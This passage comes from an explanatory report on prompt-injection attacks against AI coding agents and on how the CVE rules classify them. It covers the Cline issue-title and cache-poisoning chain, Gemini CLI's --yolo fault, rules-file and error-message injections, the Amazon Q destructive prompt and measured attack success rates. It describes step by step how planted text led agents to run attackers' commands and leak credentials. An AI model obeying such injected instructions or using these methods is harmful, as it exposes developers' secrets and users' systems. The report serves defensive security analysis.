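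The argument that users accepted the risk, however, has become weaker since July. Everyone exposed to Friendly Fire at that time had turned on automatic approval. On 14 August, Anthropic began making auto mode the default. Users get a notice, but many never made the choice that PromptArmor's reasoning depends on. A company that picks the setting for its customers has to take more responsibility for what the setting lets through.

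### What the two companies changed

Khlaaf and Milanov told both companies about Friendly Fire, although they say it falls outside the companies' disclosure policies. They mention no reply from either company, and Hall and Engelbrecht mention none from Anthropic. Neither attack appears to have received a CVE ID or a fix of its own.

Both companies have since changed their approval systems. OpenAI released a new version of Auto-review around the end of July. Anthropic gave its classifier more information, such as whether a repository is public, and made it block outright any attempt to send code or secrets to outside destinations. Anthropic didn't connect these changes to either attack in its announcement. The block would be of limited use against those attacks, because once an attacker's program is running, it can send files itself without a tool call for the classifier to review.

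Willison notes that in a few of Rehberger's runs, Claude detected that the machine was compromised and tried to stop the malicious program, but auto mode's classifier blocked the command.

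## Coding agents in build pipelines, where anyone can supply the input

ahacker1's attack on Copilot needed a project maintainer to click a button on a GitHub issue. Many projects now run coding agents on a server that starts them whenever someone opens an issue or proposes a change, with no click at all. On a public project, that someone can be any GitHub user. In February 2026, an unknown person used a stolen credential to publish an altered version of the coding agent Cline, and the likeliest route to that credential began with the title of a GitHub issue.

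### Continuous integration and GitHub Actions

Continuous integration (CI) means servers build and test a project automatically whenever its code changes. Suppose the developer of the recipe website keeps its code on GitHub. When a contributor opens a pull request (a proposal to change the code), a server can download the proposed version and run the tests before the developer has looked at it. In many projects, a server also automatically packages each release and uploads it for users. Programmers call the whole sequence a pipeline.

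GitHub's system for build pipelines is GitHub Actions (Wang, Hou and colleagues, 2026, *Demystifying and Detecting Agentic Workflow Injection Vulnerabilities in GitHub Actions*). Maintainers write workflow files, each of which names an event, such as a new issue, and the steps to run when it happens. The steps run on a machine called a runner. A step can be a command or a reusable "action" that someone else has published. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each publish an action that runs their coding agent. In September 2026, *GitInject* (Isbarov, Suleymanov and colleagues, 2026) found about 30,300 workflow files on GitHub that refer to Anthropic's action, 2,200 to OpenAI's and 1,600 to Google's.

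Maintainers use these agents to review pull requests, sort new issues and fix failing tests, so the agents have to read what strangers write. On a laptop, the agent usually doesn't read a stranger's text until the developer downloads a project or asks it to read something. In a pipeline, the stranger decides when the agent runs, and may be able to put text straight into its prompt by typing it into an issue.

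Nobody is at the runner to answer approval prompts, so the maintainers have to decide in advance what the agent may do. The runner also holds credentials. GitHub gives each workflow a token for working on the project, and release workflows hold further tokens for publishing the software. An attacker who steals a publishing token can send malicious code to everyone who installs the next version.

### From an issue title to Cline's publishing tokens

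On 21 December 2025, Cline's maintainers added a workflow in which Claude Code read and answered new issues. Writing on Cline's behalf, Rizwan (2026) explains in *Post-mortem* that they let any GitHub user trigger the workflow and gave Claude access to a terminal. The workflow copied each issue's title into the prompt.

The security researcher Adnan Khan, writing as adnanthekhan, in *Clinejection*, worked out how an attacker could get from there to a release.

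1. The attacker opens an issue. Its title resembles an error message and tells the agent to install a helper package before going on.
2. Claude requests the installation. The package's address seems to belong to Cline's own repository, but the code is in the attacker's copy of it.
3. The installer, npm, automatically runs a script that comes with the package. The attacker now has code execution on the runner, and Claude has had no chance to inspect the script.
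4. This workflow has no publishing tokens, but it shares a cache with the workflow that releases a test version of Cline every night. A cache stores downloaded files to save time on later runs. The attacker's script fills it with junk until GitHub deletes the older files, then saves tampered files under the same names.
5. The nightly workflow loads the tampered files, which send its publishing tokens to the attacker.
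6. The attacker publishes an altered version of Cline.

Only the first two steps involve prompt injection. The maintainers had prevented the workflow that read issues from changing Cline's code, but an attacker could get around that limit through the shared cache. The fourth step had become easier a month earlier, on 20 November 2025, when GitHub began clearing overfull caches immediately instead of once every 24 hours. The tokens in the nightly workflow could also publish Cline's ordinary releases, because the sites that distribute Cline tie a token to a publisher or a package, and the nightly and ordinary versions shared these.

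### What Khan demonstrated and what the attacker did

Khan tested the first three steps in a copy of Cline's repository, where Claude Opus 4.5 installed the package in every attempt. Khan did not try to steal Cline's tokens, so the later steps were a prediction, although Khan had used the same cache technique successfully on other projects. Khan reported the flaw to Cline on 1 January 2026, tried several more times to reach someone, and published the details on 9 February. Cline removed the workflow within 30 minutes of publication.

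By then, someone had already tried the attack on Cline itself. *Agent Compromised by Agent To Deploy an Agent* (Bargury, 2026) describes a deleted issue recovered from an archive of public GitHub activity. An account called `glthub-actions`, with an L in place of the I in "github", had opened the issue on 28 January, twelve days before Khan's post. Its title was much like the ones in Khan's tests. Bargury thinks the attacker found the method in Khan's test repository, which had been public.

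Between 31 January and 3 February, Cline's nightly release workflow failed several times in a way that Khan recognised as a trace of Cacheract, a public cache-tampering tool that Khan had written. On 10 February, an anonymous person emailed Khan claiming to have working credentials for publishing Cline. Khan told Cline, which replied that it had already replaced all of them. Rizwan writes that Cline had actually deleted the wrong npm token, and that npm's management page wrongly showed no active tokens. On 17 February, someone used the surviving token to publish version 2.3.0 of Cline's command-line tool.

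This account still has a gap. Khan calls the issue workflow only the "most obvious path" for the theft, and Bargury could not recover the script that the attacker's package would have run. Bargury still attributes both the January issue and the February release to the same person with high confidence. The evidence is much better for the issue than for the release, since a thief can pass a token on to someone else. But the issue, the failed releases and the email all fit Khan's chain closely, and Rizwan offers no other explanation for the theft.

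The altered release did little harm, and Henrik Plate of the security company Endor Labs, quoted by The Hacker News (2026), rated the overall impact low. The Cline program in it was identical to the previous version, and the only addition was a script that installed OpenClaw, a legitimate AI agent that the users hadn't asked for. The attacker could have used the same token to publish malware. Cline replaced the release after about eight hours, and its editor extensions were unaffected. Bargury suspects that the attacker was a bug hunter who wanted to prove a point, partly because the same account had just attacked a test repository that the company New Relic had set up for bug hunters.

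Public databases list the altered release, but apparently not the workflow that made it possible. Cline's advisory about the release, OSV's *GHSA-9ppg-jx86-fqw7* (2026), shows no CVE ID. GCVE lists the release as malware under MAL-2026-1380. The workflow was part of Cline's own infrastructure, so users had no faulty version of it to update. Rizwan still calls it a prompt injection vulnerability, and compares it to giving every GitHub user a terminal on the runner. This comparison implies that the fault lies more in Cline's settings than in Claude.

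### Google's Gemini CLI advisory

Cline's maintainers had chosen to give Claude a full terminal. Gemini CLI, Google's command-line agent, had a flaw that exposed even maintainers who had tried to restrict the agent. Google's advisory of 24 April, included in OSV's *GHSA-wpqr-6v78-jr5g* (2026), describes two faults that affected headless mode, in which the agent runs unattended.

One flaw concerned workspace trust. On a developer's machine, Gemini CLI loaded a folder's configuration only if the user had trusted the folder, but in headless mode it trusted every folder automatically. A stranger could therefore open a pull request containing a configuration file with malicious environment variables, and a workflow that reviewed the request could run the stranger's command. The command ran before the sandbox started, according to MITRE's *Unauthenticated Remote Code Execution in Gemini CLI CI/CD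 Workflows* (2026). As with MCPoison in Cursor, the attacker didn't have to mislead a model.

The other fault did involve prompt injection. Gemini CLI has an auto-approve mode called `--yolo`, which maintainers could combine with a list of permitted commands. A workflow for sorting issues might permit only `echo`, which prints text. But in `--yolo` mode, Gemini CLI ignored the details of the list and allowed any command, so an injected instruction could run commands the maintainers hadn't permitted. As with the Copilot flaws, a check the maintainers relied on did not work.

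Google's advisory has the maximum severity score of 10.0. An attacker needed no special access and no action from a victim. Version 0.39.1 enforces the list of commands in `--yolo` mode and no longer trusts folders by default in headless mode. Google accepted that this would break some existing workflows. Maintainers can restore trust with a single setting, but Google tells those who handle strangers' input to read its hardening guidance first. Anyone who adds the setting just to get a broken workflow running will bring back part of the old risk.

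Dan Lisichkin of Pillar Security found the `--yolo` fault. *My Agentic Trust Issues* (Lisichkin, 2026) reports a test on draco, a real Google repository. The text of a public issue led Gemini to copy the runner's environment variables, including an API key, into that same issue. The researchers blanked the issue and reported the leak immediately.

They also found a way to take over the repository of Gemini CLI itself. The workflow was designed to keep its GitHub token out of the agent's environment, but an earlier step had saved a copy in a Git configuration file that the agent could read. That token could start other workflows, one of which had permission to change the code. Pillar carried out the full attack only in its own copy of the workflows, after loosening the instructions that told Gemini how to label issues. The test is therefore good evidence of what a misled agent could have reached,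 but weaker evidence that an attacker could have misled Gemini under Google's original instructions. However, Lisichkin notes that the model had refused five researchers who asked for secrets by name, and then ran Pillar's command, which didn't mention secrets.

When The Hacker News (2026) covered the advisory in April, the flaw had no CVE ID. Google assigned CVE-2026-12537 on 24 June, but the record covers only the configuration file. It doesn't mention prompt injection or credit Lisichkin. The severity score depends on the version of the scoring formula. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-12537* (2026) lists 10.0, the maximum, under version 4.0 and 7.8 under version 3.

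Anthropic did assign a CVE ID, CVE-2026-54316, to an attack of this kind after releasing several patches. eSecurity Planet's *Critical Flaws Found in Anthropic, Google, and OpenAI Coding Agents* (2026) summarises the research, presented at the Black Hat security conference, in which an issue in Anthropic's own repository led Claude Code to execute code and expose GitHub and Anthropic credentials.

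### Searching 13,392 workflows

Wang and colleagues studied how common such workflows are. They call the flaw agentic workflow injection (AWI) and define it as a stranger's text reaching an agent's input and then influencing what the agent or the workflow does.

They distinguish two patterns. In "prompt-to-agent" injection, the text leads the agent to misuse its tools, as in the Cline case. In "prompt-to-script" injection, the agent might only write an answer, but a later step acts on it. Their example comes from OpenAI's repository for Codex, where Codex chose labels for each new issue and an ordinary script applied them. Taking away the agent's tools would not prevent this kind of attack, because the script applies the labels.

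The researchers built a program that traces strangers' text through workflow files, and ran it on 13,392 workflows from 10,792 repositories. It flagged 519 possible flaws, and the researchers confirmed that 496 were exploitable. They counted 343 of these as previously unknown and chose 187 to report first. By the time they wrote the paper, 26 maintainers had replied, and 24 cases had been accepted or fixed.

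The 496 cases are equivalent to about 3.7% of the workflows. Not all of them would let an attacker steal a publishing token, because the definition covers making an agent apply the wrong label as well as making it run a command. The cases are also exploitable only under the study's assumptions, and most of the maintainers had not yet given their view. However, the program may have missed some flaws. Its reported precision of 95.6% measures how often its alarms were correct, not how many flaws it overlooked.

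The study also suggests that maintainers make this mistake because few actions have an explicit option for restricting who can trigger them. Wang and colleagues found such an option in only 21 of the 1,033 apparently AI-assisted actions they collected from GitHub's marketplace or their own searches. Nearly a third of the 1,033 turned out not to use a language model.

### GitInject's attacks on live workflows

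Isbarov and colleagues tested fewer workflows but ran real attacks on them. Their software, GitInject, creates a temporary GitHub repository, installs a workflow, submits a malicious issue or pull request and checks what happens. They tried eleven attacks on five workflows, using agents from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Cline. Every provider's agent was vulnerable to at least one attack that the researchers rated high severity. They ran each attack five times, and on GitHub the outcome never varied between runs.

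The most serious attacks used rules files, such as `CLAUDE.md` and `AGENTS.md`. A contributor to the recipe website could propose a change that opens the calculator, and include a rules file with instructions for agents to overlook it. The workflow downloads the proposed version to review it, and the agent loads the rules file as instructions from the project's owners before reading any of the code. This happens before the developer has accepted any part of the pull request.

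Isbarov and colleagues found that leading models increasingly resist instructions in a pull request's description, which they receive as ordinary user input. Instructions in a rules file get around this resistance because the agent gives them more authority. GitInject's attacks through rules files led agents to reveal credentials or miss a malicious change. Maintainers can fix this without a better model, for example by having the workflow load rules files only from the version of the project they have already accepted.

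Tests on real runners gave very different results from simulations. The researchers tested 69 possible attack routes with GitInject, and 14 worked. They also tried the same routes in three well-known simulations of attacks on agents. AgentDojo predicted success for only 4 of the 14, and InjecAgent and ToolEmu for none. A real runner keeps a GitHub token in a Git configuration file, as Lisichkin found at Google, but the simulated machines had no such file. AgentDojo also predicted success for 8 routes that GitHub's own restrictions blocked.

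Two choices in the study affect how far its results apply. For Gemini, the researchers changed the event that starts the workflow so that pull requests from outsiders could reach the repository's secrets. Projects that keep the original setting are less exposed. The researchers also left out projects that require a maintainer to approve each run. Refusing approval would stop all eleven attacks, but approving a run would expose the agent to the same text.

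### The prompt as payload: Amazon Q, July 2025

In the Cline case, the attacker probably got in using a prompt, and the payload was an ordinary installation script. In an attack on Amazon's coding assistant the previous summer, by contrast, someone got into the pipeline by ordinary means and put a destructive prompt into an official release as the payload.

AWS's *Security Update for Amazon Q Developer Extension for Visual Studio Code* (2025) attributes the attack to a GitHub token with overly broad permissions in the configuration of CodeBuild, AWS's build service. The attacker used the token to add malicious code to the extension's public repository, and AWS's release process automatically included that code in version 1.84.0. INCIBE's *CVE-2025-8217* (2025) explains that the code ran when the extension started and was designed to send the prompt to Amazon Q's command-line agent. A syntax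 error made the call fail, and AWS found no changes to customers' systems. AWS replaced the credentials, withdrew the release and published a clean version, 1.85.0.

Better resistance to prompt injection would not have kept this attacker out, because the attacker did not have to mislead an agent to get in. It might not have protected users either. The agent would have received the prompt from software on the user's own machine, much as it receives a genuine request. It could have refused because the request was destructive, but it would have had little reason to suspect that a stranger had written it. The attacker's code was also already running inside the extension, so it could probably have deleted files without an agent.

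INCIBE lists scores of only 5.1 and 4.0 for the flaw under the two versions of the formula, presumably because the code didn't work. AWS gave the release a CVE ID, although the CVE rules treat maliciously modified products as a special case. Cline's altered release, whose added script did work, appears to have no CVE ID.

### GitLab and commands attributed to the wrong person

GitLab also runs agents in its pipelines, and in August 2026 it fixed a flaw similar to the rules-file attacks in GitInject. OSV's *CVE-2026-18252* (2026) describes how a user with the developer role on a project could run commands in the pipeline through configuration that the Claude agent read. The attacker needed that role, whereas the attackers in GitInject were outsiders.

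GitLab disclosed a more unusual flaw, CVE-2026-96893, on 13 October. A logged-in user could insert text into an agent's instructions, and the agent might then run commands that GitLab attributed to somebody else. Security researchers call such an agent a confused deputy, because someone who lacks its legitimate authority tricks it into using that authority for them.

On the recipe website, a contributor might plant text that reaches the agent while it is working for the developer. If the agent then ran a harmful command, GitLab's records could show the developer as responsible. An investigation would start with the wrong person, and a colleague checking the records might let the command pass because it carried the developer's name. GitLab does not state whether such commands also ran with the permissions of the person named in the records.

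A GitLab employee, Mert Coskuner, found the flaw, and GitLab fixed it in versions 19.2.8, 19.3.5 and 19.4.2. Its severity score was 7.3, and CISA recorded no known exploitation. GCVE's *Improper Neutralization of Input Used for LLM Prompting* lists it under CWE-1427, which covers software that builds prompts in a way that leaves the model unable to distinguish users' text from the developer's instructions. Microsoft had usually named a missing check on the agent's actions as the weakness in Copilot, whereas GitLab placed the fault earlier, in its own code that assembles the conversation the model reads.

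## How often injected instructions lead to executed commands

When Isbarov and colleagues repeated an attack on GitHub's runners, it gave the same result all five times. Many other injection attacks are less predictable. Johann Rehberger's invisible text worked on Copilot only some of the time. The AI Now Institute gave no success rate for Friendly Fire. Published rates for coding agents run from well under 1% to about 95%. Some models resist injection better than others, but the tests also differ in how success is defined, how many attempts the attacker gets and whether the attacker can learn from failures.

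### AIShellJack and the editors of 2025

Liu and colleagues built a test program called AIShellJack to measure how often a poisoned rules file makes an agent run a command. They ran it in 2025 on Cursor 1.2.2 and on GitHub Copilot in Visual Studio Code 1.102. Those mid-2025 editors and their models are now more than a year old, so the results don't describe the tools a developer would install today.

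In each test, AIShellJack opened one of five open-source projects, written in TypeScript, Python, C++ or JavaScript, and added a rules file containing a malicious instruction. It then prompted the agent to refactor the code (reorganise it without changing what it does) according to the rules, waited up to three minutes for a response, and logged every terminal command.

The researchers wrote 314 of these instructions, or payloads, covering 70 techniques in MITRE ATT&CK, a catalogue of methods that real attackers use. They started from a public collection of commands for testing security software and removed giveaway words such as "steal" from the descriptions. Most payloads described a goal, such as creating a user account, and left the agent to work out the command. When one payload asked for Amazon cloud credentials, Cursor searched the whole disk, then narrowed its search to the home folders.

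Both editors ran with approval prompts turned off and no list of forbidden commands, so little besides the model itself could stop an attack. The results therefore don't measure how often attacks succeed when developers read each command before allowing it.

AIShellJack counted an attack as successful if the logged commands matched at least a fifth of the expected command's parts. A smaller match also counted if it went beyond routine setup, such as creating a folder. Two of the researchers checked 339 of the 2,826 results by hand and found that the program's classifications were 99.1% accurate. They also found that 89.6% of the successful attacks had done everything the payload described, so a reported success rate of 84% would correspond to roughly 75% for complete attacks.

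The table shows the success rates on the TypeScript project. In Auto mode, Cursor chooses the model itself.

| Model | Cursor | GitHub Copilot |
|---|---|---|
| Auto mode | 83.4% | – |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 69.1% | 52.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.8% | 41.1% |

Gemini 2.5 Pro was easier to mislead than Claude Sonnet 4 in Cursor but harder to mislead in Copilot. An attack success rate for a model therefore means little without the editor's name, because each editor supplies its own instructions and tools. Across the five projects, the rate for Cursor's Auto mode ranged from 66.9% to 84.1%.

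Execution rates also varied by type of attack. In Auto mode, Cursor carried out 91.1% of the payloads that gathered information about the machine, probably because such commands look like ordinary development work. The rate was 68.2% for payloads that sought passwords and other credentials, 62.7% for those that set up lasting access, and 55.6% for those that sent data out. Payloads for gaining initial access had the highest rate, 93.3%, but there were only three of them.

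The wording of the payload affected the success rate far more than the developer's request did. In a smaller test with 20 payloads, the researchers tried five requests, including one unrelated to the rules file, and 15 to 19 attacks succeeded with each. When they changed how the payload presented the command, the number of successes ranged from 19 to zero. Calling the command a mandatory first step worked well, but just saying it was for debugging never worked.

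The attacker in these experiments couldn't adapt, and each test ran only once. Running many payloads once each gives a reasonable average success rate but weak evidence about any one payload, since one that failed might have worked on the next try.

In a follow-up article, *How Agentic AI Coding Assistants Become the Attacker's Shell*, Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) call the problem a "fundamental architectural flaw". Their attacks worked in every combination of editor and model they tried. But they tested only rules files, which agents are designed to follow, so the success rates may be higher than for text in a README or a bug report.

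### Error messages and optimised rules files

Agents also act on error messages, some of which come from software that someone else controls. Fu, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *CARI* with a small to-do application that contacted a server the attacker controlled. They asked the agent to repair a failing test. When the agent ran the test, the server returned an error that presented the attacker's instruction as part of the repair.

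Across five models, four programming languages and ten kinds of attack, the agent did what the attacker wanted in 2,845 of 3,000 trials, or 94.8%. The researchers ran each combination of model, language and attack 15 times, so 94.8% is the average success rate of a single attempt. In every trial of one attack, the agent installed the attacker's package or added it to the project. The attacker used fixed text and could not revise it after a failure. The models included small or older ones, such as GPT-5.4-mini and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and ran in a simple research agent. In commercial products with default settings, the rate was 61.3% for Codex and 58.7% for Claude Code.

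Fu and colleagues also put identical text in three places. With Claude Sonnet 4.5, it succeeded 2.2% of the time in an ordinary project file, 57.8% in a log, and 97.8% in an error message that appeared after the agent's own action. GPT-5.4-mini showed the same pattern. After a test fails, the agent's next task is to fix it, so an instruction presented as the fix fits that task. An evaluation that only plants text in files could therefore greatly underestimate the risk from a hostile server.

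Attackers can also test and refine an injection before publishing it. Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Package Hallucination Attacks on Coding Agents through Prompt Injection in Rule Files*, wrote a program that rewrites a malicious rule over 20 rounds. The rule tells a coding agent to use the attacker's package in place of a well-known one. After each round, the program tests the new wordings on the attacker's own copy of an agent and keeps the best. The attacker then publishes one finished rules file and can't adjust it further.

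The optimised files led agents to import the attacker's package in 79.29% of cases, and the package ran in 67.68%. With a standard handwritten injection, the rates were 14.99% and 11.35%. These averages were measured on fairly small open models, with an attacker who had practised on the same model and agent as the victim's. The attack reportedly also transfers to other models and agents.

### System cards and attackers who practise

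Attacks succeed much less often against the newest large models, at least when the attacks are not adapted to them. Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Fable 5.1 (1 September 2026), a report on the company's tests of the model, includes two prompt injection tests by the security company Gray Swan. In both, an attack counts as successful if the model follows an injected instruction, even if it doesn't run a command.

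In one test, Gray Swan used 1,804 fixed attacks from its public competitions, chosen because they had worked well across different models. An attacker had a 0.1% chance of success against Fable 5.1 with one attempt and a 1.0% chance with 15 attempts. In the coding scenarios alone, the chance with 15 attempts was 0.3%.

Gray Swan ran the same test on other companies' models. Google's Gemini 3.7 Flash did best among them, with an attack success rate of 9.2% after 15 attempts, while most were between 24% and 53%. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) gives 20.0% after 15 attempts for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, quoting Anthropic's July 2026 *System Card* for Claude Opus 5. These comparisons combine coding with other tasks, and Anthropic doesn't know whether the other companies' models had extra safeguards.

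Opus 5 scored 2.0% after 15 attempts in July and 4.8% in September. Gray Swan added nine scenarios and 670 attacks in between, which probably made the test harder.

The other test gave the attacker much more practice. It used Shade, a Gray Swan program that learns to write injections. Shade had trained on 40 coding scenarios against earlier Claude models, and it then got 200 attempts at each of the same scenarios against the new ones. Gray Swan did not retrain it for Fable 5.1, but 9.26% of its attempts against that model still succeeded, with at least one success in 31 of the 40 scenarios. When Anthropic turned on its injection probes, which scan what an agent reads, the success rate fell to 2.05%, and the number of scenarios with at least one success fell to 18.

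Anthropic describes this test as deliberately permissive, because a real attacker usually doesn't know the target's exact setup and risks detection with every attempt. In Claude Code, auto mode's classifier might also block the resulting action. But a public project that runs an agent on every new issue gives attackers many attempts, and they can study its workflow file beforehand.

The two tests rank the two models in opposite order. In July, the fixed attacks had a success rate after 15 attempts of 2.0% against Opus 5 and 5.9% against Sonnet 5. Shade succeeded in 27 scenarios against Opus 5 and 7 against Sonnet 5. A good score against fixed attacks is therefore a poor guide to how a model will do against someone who keeps inventing new ones.

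Filters that look for injected text have a similar weakness. Maloyan and Namiot list six that each reportedly let through less than 12% of attacks. When other researchers adapted their attacks to the filters, between 78% and 93% got through.

### The chance of success over many attempts

Suppose the recipe website runs a coding agent on every new issue, and a stranger's instruction to open the calculator has a 1% chance of working each time. The stranger opens 100 issues. If each attempt is independent, meaning that the result of one has no bearing on the others, the chance of at least one success is:

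1 - (1 - p)^n

Here p is the chance that one attempt succeeds and n is the number of attempts. A single attempt has a 0.99 chance of failing, so the chance that all 100 fail is 0.99^100, or about 0.37. The stranger therefore has about a 63% chance of opening the calculator at least once, or about 95% with 300 issues.

In practice, attempts are rarely independent. The table compares the formula with measured results for three Claude models. The figures for Opus 4.5 come from The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, those for Opus 4.6 from VentureBeat, and those for Opus 5 from the Shade test.

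| Model and test | Success per attempt | Attempts | Formula | Measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5, strong attacks | 4.7% | 10 | 38% | 33.6% |
| Opus 4.5, strong attacks | 4.7% | 100 | 99% | 63% |
| Opus 4.6, graphical interface | 17.8% | 200 | Almost 100% | 78.6% |
| Opus 5, coding | 2.68% | 200 | 99.6% | 67.5% |

The formula gives too high a figure because some situations are much easier to attack than others. If the calculator instruction had a 2% chance of working in half of all projects and no chance in the rest, the average would still be 1%. But at least one of 100 attempts on a randomly chosen project would succeed only 43% of the time, because more attempts don't help in projects where the attack can't work.

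Attempts can also succeed or fail together because many people use the same tool. If 100 developers open the same poisoned project with the same model and nearly identical settings, the attack may work on most of them or on none. An average success rate of 1% would still mean one victim per 100 developers in the long run, but the victims would come in clusters.

The formula can give too low a figure for an attacker who learns from each failure, because the chance of success rises with practice. Wang and colleagues achieved a fivefold improvement this way before the victim had seen any attempt.

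### Reproducing a report

A vendor that receives a vulnerability report normally follows the researcher's steps to see whether the attack works. If it works 5% of the time, an employee who tries it 20 times has a 36% chance of never seeing it succeed, and could close a correct report as false. The employee would need 59 attempts for a 95% chance of seeing at least one success, or 299 attempts if the attack works 1% of the time.

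A video of one successful run proves that the attack is possible, but it doesn't show how often the attack fails. A useful report therefore has to include the number of attempts, how many succeeded, and the exact model and settings.

None of this applies to a flaw like MCPoison, which should work every time because it doesn't depend on a model. Even when an attack requires misleading a model, the vendor can test the faulty software separately by making the harmful tool call itself. For example, Copilot's vendor could have checked, without using a model, whether Copilot was able to edit its own approval settings.

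### Proving a fix

Training a model to resist an attack can only be shown to make the attack rarer, whereas a vendor that fixes ordinary software can usually point to the faulty code and show that the attack no longer works. According to VentureBeat, Opus 4.6 resisted all 200 attempts in a coding test in February 2026. If the attempts were independent, the attack's true success rate could still be as high as about 1.5%, at 95% confidence.

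Small changes in attack success rates are hard to distinguish from chance. A fall from five successful attacks in 100 attempts to one in 100 could easily be chance. In the Shade test, attacks on Sonnet 5 without extended thinking succeeded in 0.20% of attempts with Anthropic's probes and 0.15% without them. With 8,000 attempts in each case, that is about 16 successes against 12, a difference too small to show that the probes made the model weaker.

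Testing only the original wording of an attack can also make a vulnerable tool appear fixed. Codex and Claude Code resisted several of the payloads that Fu and colleagues first tried, which contained explicit commands or file paths. Several of these worked after the researchers reworded them to present the actions as routine troubleshooting.

### Naming the affected versions

Users need to know which versions of a product are vulnerable, but the version of a coding agent doesn't determine which model it uses. In AIShellJack's tests, attacks on the same version of Cursor succeeded between 69.1% and 83.4% of the time on the same project, depending on the model. A company can also replace or retrain a model on its own servers without updating the program on the developer's machine, so an attack might stop working, or start working again, while the version stays the same.

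Results reported for one model may include answers from another. When Fable 5.1's safety filters block a request related to cybersecurity or biology, Anthropic can have an older model, Opus 4.8, answer instead. This happened in roughly half of the coding runs in Gray Swan's test with fixed attacks. The two models did about equally well in the test overall, so the substitution hardly affected the result, but it might matter for another attack.

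The share of requests that each model handles can also change. Anthropic released Fable 5.2 in November, and Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that its filters blocked about 55% fewer requests in early testing than Fable 5.1's. More requests stay with the newer model as a result, so an attack that worked on a substitute model in September might now reach a different one.

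Professional testers also have trouble keeping track of such changes. Gray Swan found that some results in Anthropic's earlier system cards had the wrong label. It had meant to test the Claude 5 models without extended thinking, but Anthropic had changed a default setting, so the models used extended thinking.

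## What the CVE rules, weakness types and severity scores make of these cases

Before assigning a CVE ID, a CNA has to decide whether the behaviour is a vulnerability. The CVE record must also identify at least one affected product, which is difficult when an attack's success depends more on the model than on the version of the coding agent. Version 4.2.0 of the CVE Program's rules, which CNAs have worked under since 25 August 2026, does not mention prompt injection. Taken together, the rules favour a CVE ID when a coding agent lacks a check it should have, and mostly count against one when an attacker has only fooled the model.

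The CVE Program doesn't apply rule changes retroactively, and vendors handled most of the cases described so far under earlier versions. The new version adds guidance on insecure default settings and on ways around detection software. In the rules, MUST marks a requirement, SHOULD a recommendation and MAY a free choice. Most of the rules on what counts as a vulnerability use SHOULD, so a vendor that disagrees has some freedom not to follow them.

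### Broken security policies

The CVE Program's definition of a vulnerability covers weaknesses in a product, and also conditions or behaviours that allow "the violation of an explicit or implicit security policy". For the Copilot flaw, the explicit policy was that terminal commands needed the user's approval, and injected text caused commands to run without it. A researcher could prove this violation without explaining why the model followed the text. The same is true of DuneSlide, where Cursor's sandbox failed to confine the agent.

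CNAs should not classify something as a vulnerability if it has no security impact, such as giving an attacker more access. Suppose the planted line in the recipe website leads the model to request the calculator, the agent shows an approval prompt, and the developer refuses. The attacker has gained nothing from the model's mistake. The case in Tenable's report about instructions in file names was similar, because the approval prompts still worked.

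An implicit policy is harder to establish. Anthropic may never have promised that Claude Code's approval prompt would name the file that an edit changes, but users reasonably rely on the prompt to show this, and it is of little use otherwise. GhostApproval therefore fits the definition of a vulnerability fairly well, even though Anthropic places it outside its threat model. But the CVE Program lets each CNA, which is often the vendor, judge whether an implicit policy was violated.

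### Default settings and users' own choices

Under the CVE rules, CNAs should treat insecure defaults as vulnerabilities, especially if they cause surprising behaviour or allow direct exploitation. Copilot's default in mid-2025 let the agent edit any file in the workspace, and few users would have expected such an edit to turn off their approval prompts. When a vendor changes a default to address a vulnerability, as Microsoft did here, other CNAs should accept that the vulnerability existed.

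Under the CVE rules, if an authorised user changes a well-documented or commonly understood setting from its default, CNAs should not treat the result as a vulnerability. This rule counts against assigning an ID to veganmosfet's attack on Copilot, in which the user had allowed all commands for the session. It would also rule out IDs for nearly all the successful attacks in the AIShellJack tests, because the researchers had turned off the approval prompts.

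But users accept only the risk they chose. The Roo Code flaw affected people who had auto-approved file writes, and it received a CVE ID because those writes could lead to commands that nobody had approved. Gemini CLI's `--yolo` fault is similar, because the agent ignored the maintainers' list of permitted commands. In its advisory, Google described this as a fault, and it could presumably fix it separately from the configuration fault covered by CVE-2026-12537, so the `--yolo` fault seems to deserve its own ID under the CVE rules.

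Since Claude Code's auto mode became the default on many plans in August 2026, a harmful command that gets through may now be the result of an insecure default. Anthropic could also argue that the default is not a vulnerability, because CNAs may decide this about a default that is consistently well documented and widely known. Anthropic documents the risk, but the default was introduced 11 days before the new rules took effect, so it was probably not widely known by then.

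### Imperfect detection

Rule 4.1.6 is the strongest argument against a CVE ID for Friendly Fire. Under this rule, CNAs should not treat a way around "inherently imperfect detection" as a vulnerability unless, for example, the technique is fundamentally ineffective or its implementation has a specific flaw. A classifier that predicts whether a command is dangerous is clearly imperfect detection, and in Friendly Fire its prediction was apparently wrong.

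Auto mode did well in Anthropic's own study, and a check that stops most attacks of one kind is hard to call fundamentally ineffective, even though Rehberger attacked it successfully with another kind. A researcher might still cite his attacks to argue otherwise, since the CVE Program sets no threshold for the term.

A CNA could extend this reasoning to the model. Developers train models to recognise and ignore injected instructions, and that training is also imperfect. On this view, an injection that gets past the training is not a vulnerability either.

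This argument is weak because an imperfect detector may be the only thing stopping a stranger from running commands in the user's terminal. In that case, the rule on insecure defaults and the rule on imperfect detection support opposite conclusions, and the CVE Program doesn't rank them. A researcher would therefore do better to report that the default settings leave the classifier as the only barrier than to report that it approved one bad command. The vendor could fix that problem by adding a sandbox, without making the classifier perfect.

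### Malicious projects and altered releases

CNAs must not treat general-purpose malicious code as a vulnerability, so neither the stranger's version of the recipe website nor the altered copy of geopy in Friendly Fire counts as one. Any vulnerability has to be in the agent that opened them.

CNAs may decide either way when someone has modified a legitimate product to be malicious. The rules therefore allow the different outcomes for the altered releases of Amazon Q and Cline, although users of both products needed to know which version to remove.

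The workflow that exposed Cline is a less typical candidate for a CVE ID. Hosted services can receive IDs, as well as software that people install. But one project used this workflow to help run its own repository, so a CNA might reasonably doubt that it was a product. The maintainers had also chosen to let any GitHub user trigger it. If that setting was well documented, the rule on users' own changes also counts against giving Anthropic's action an ID.

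### One mistake in several products

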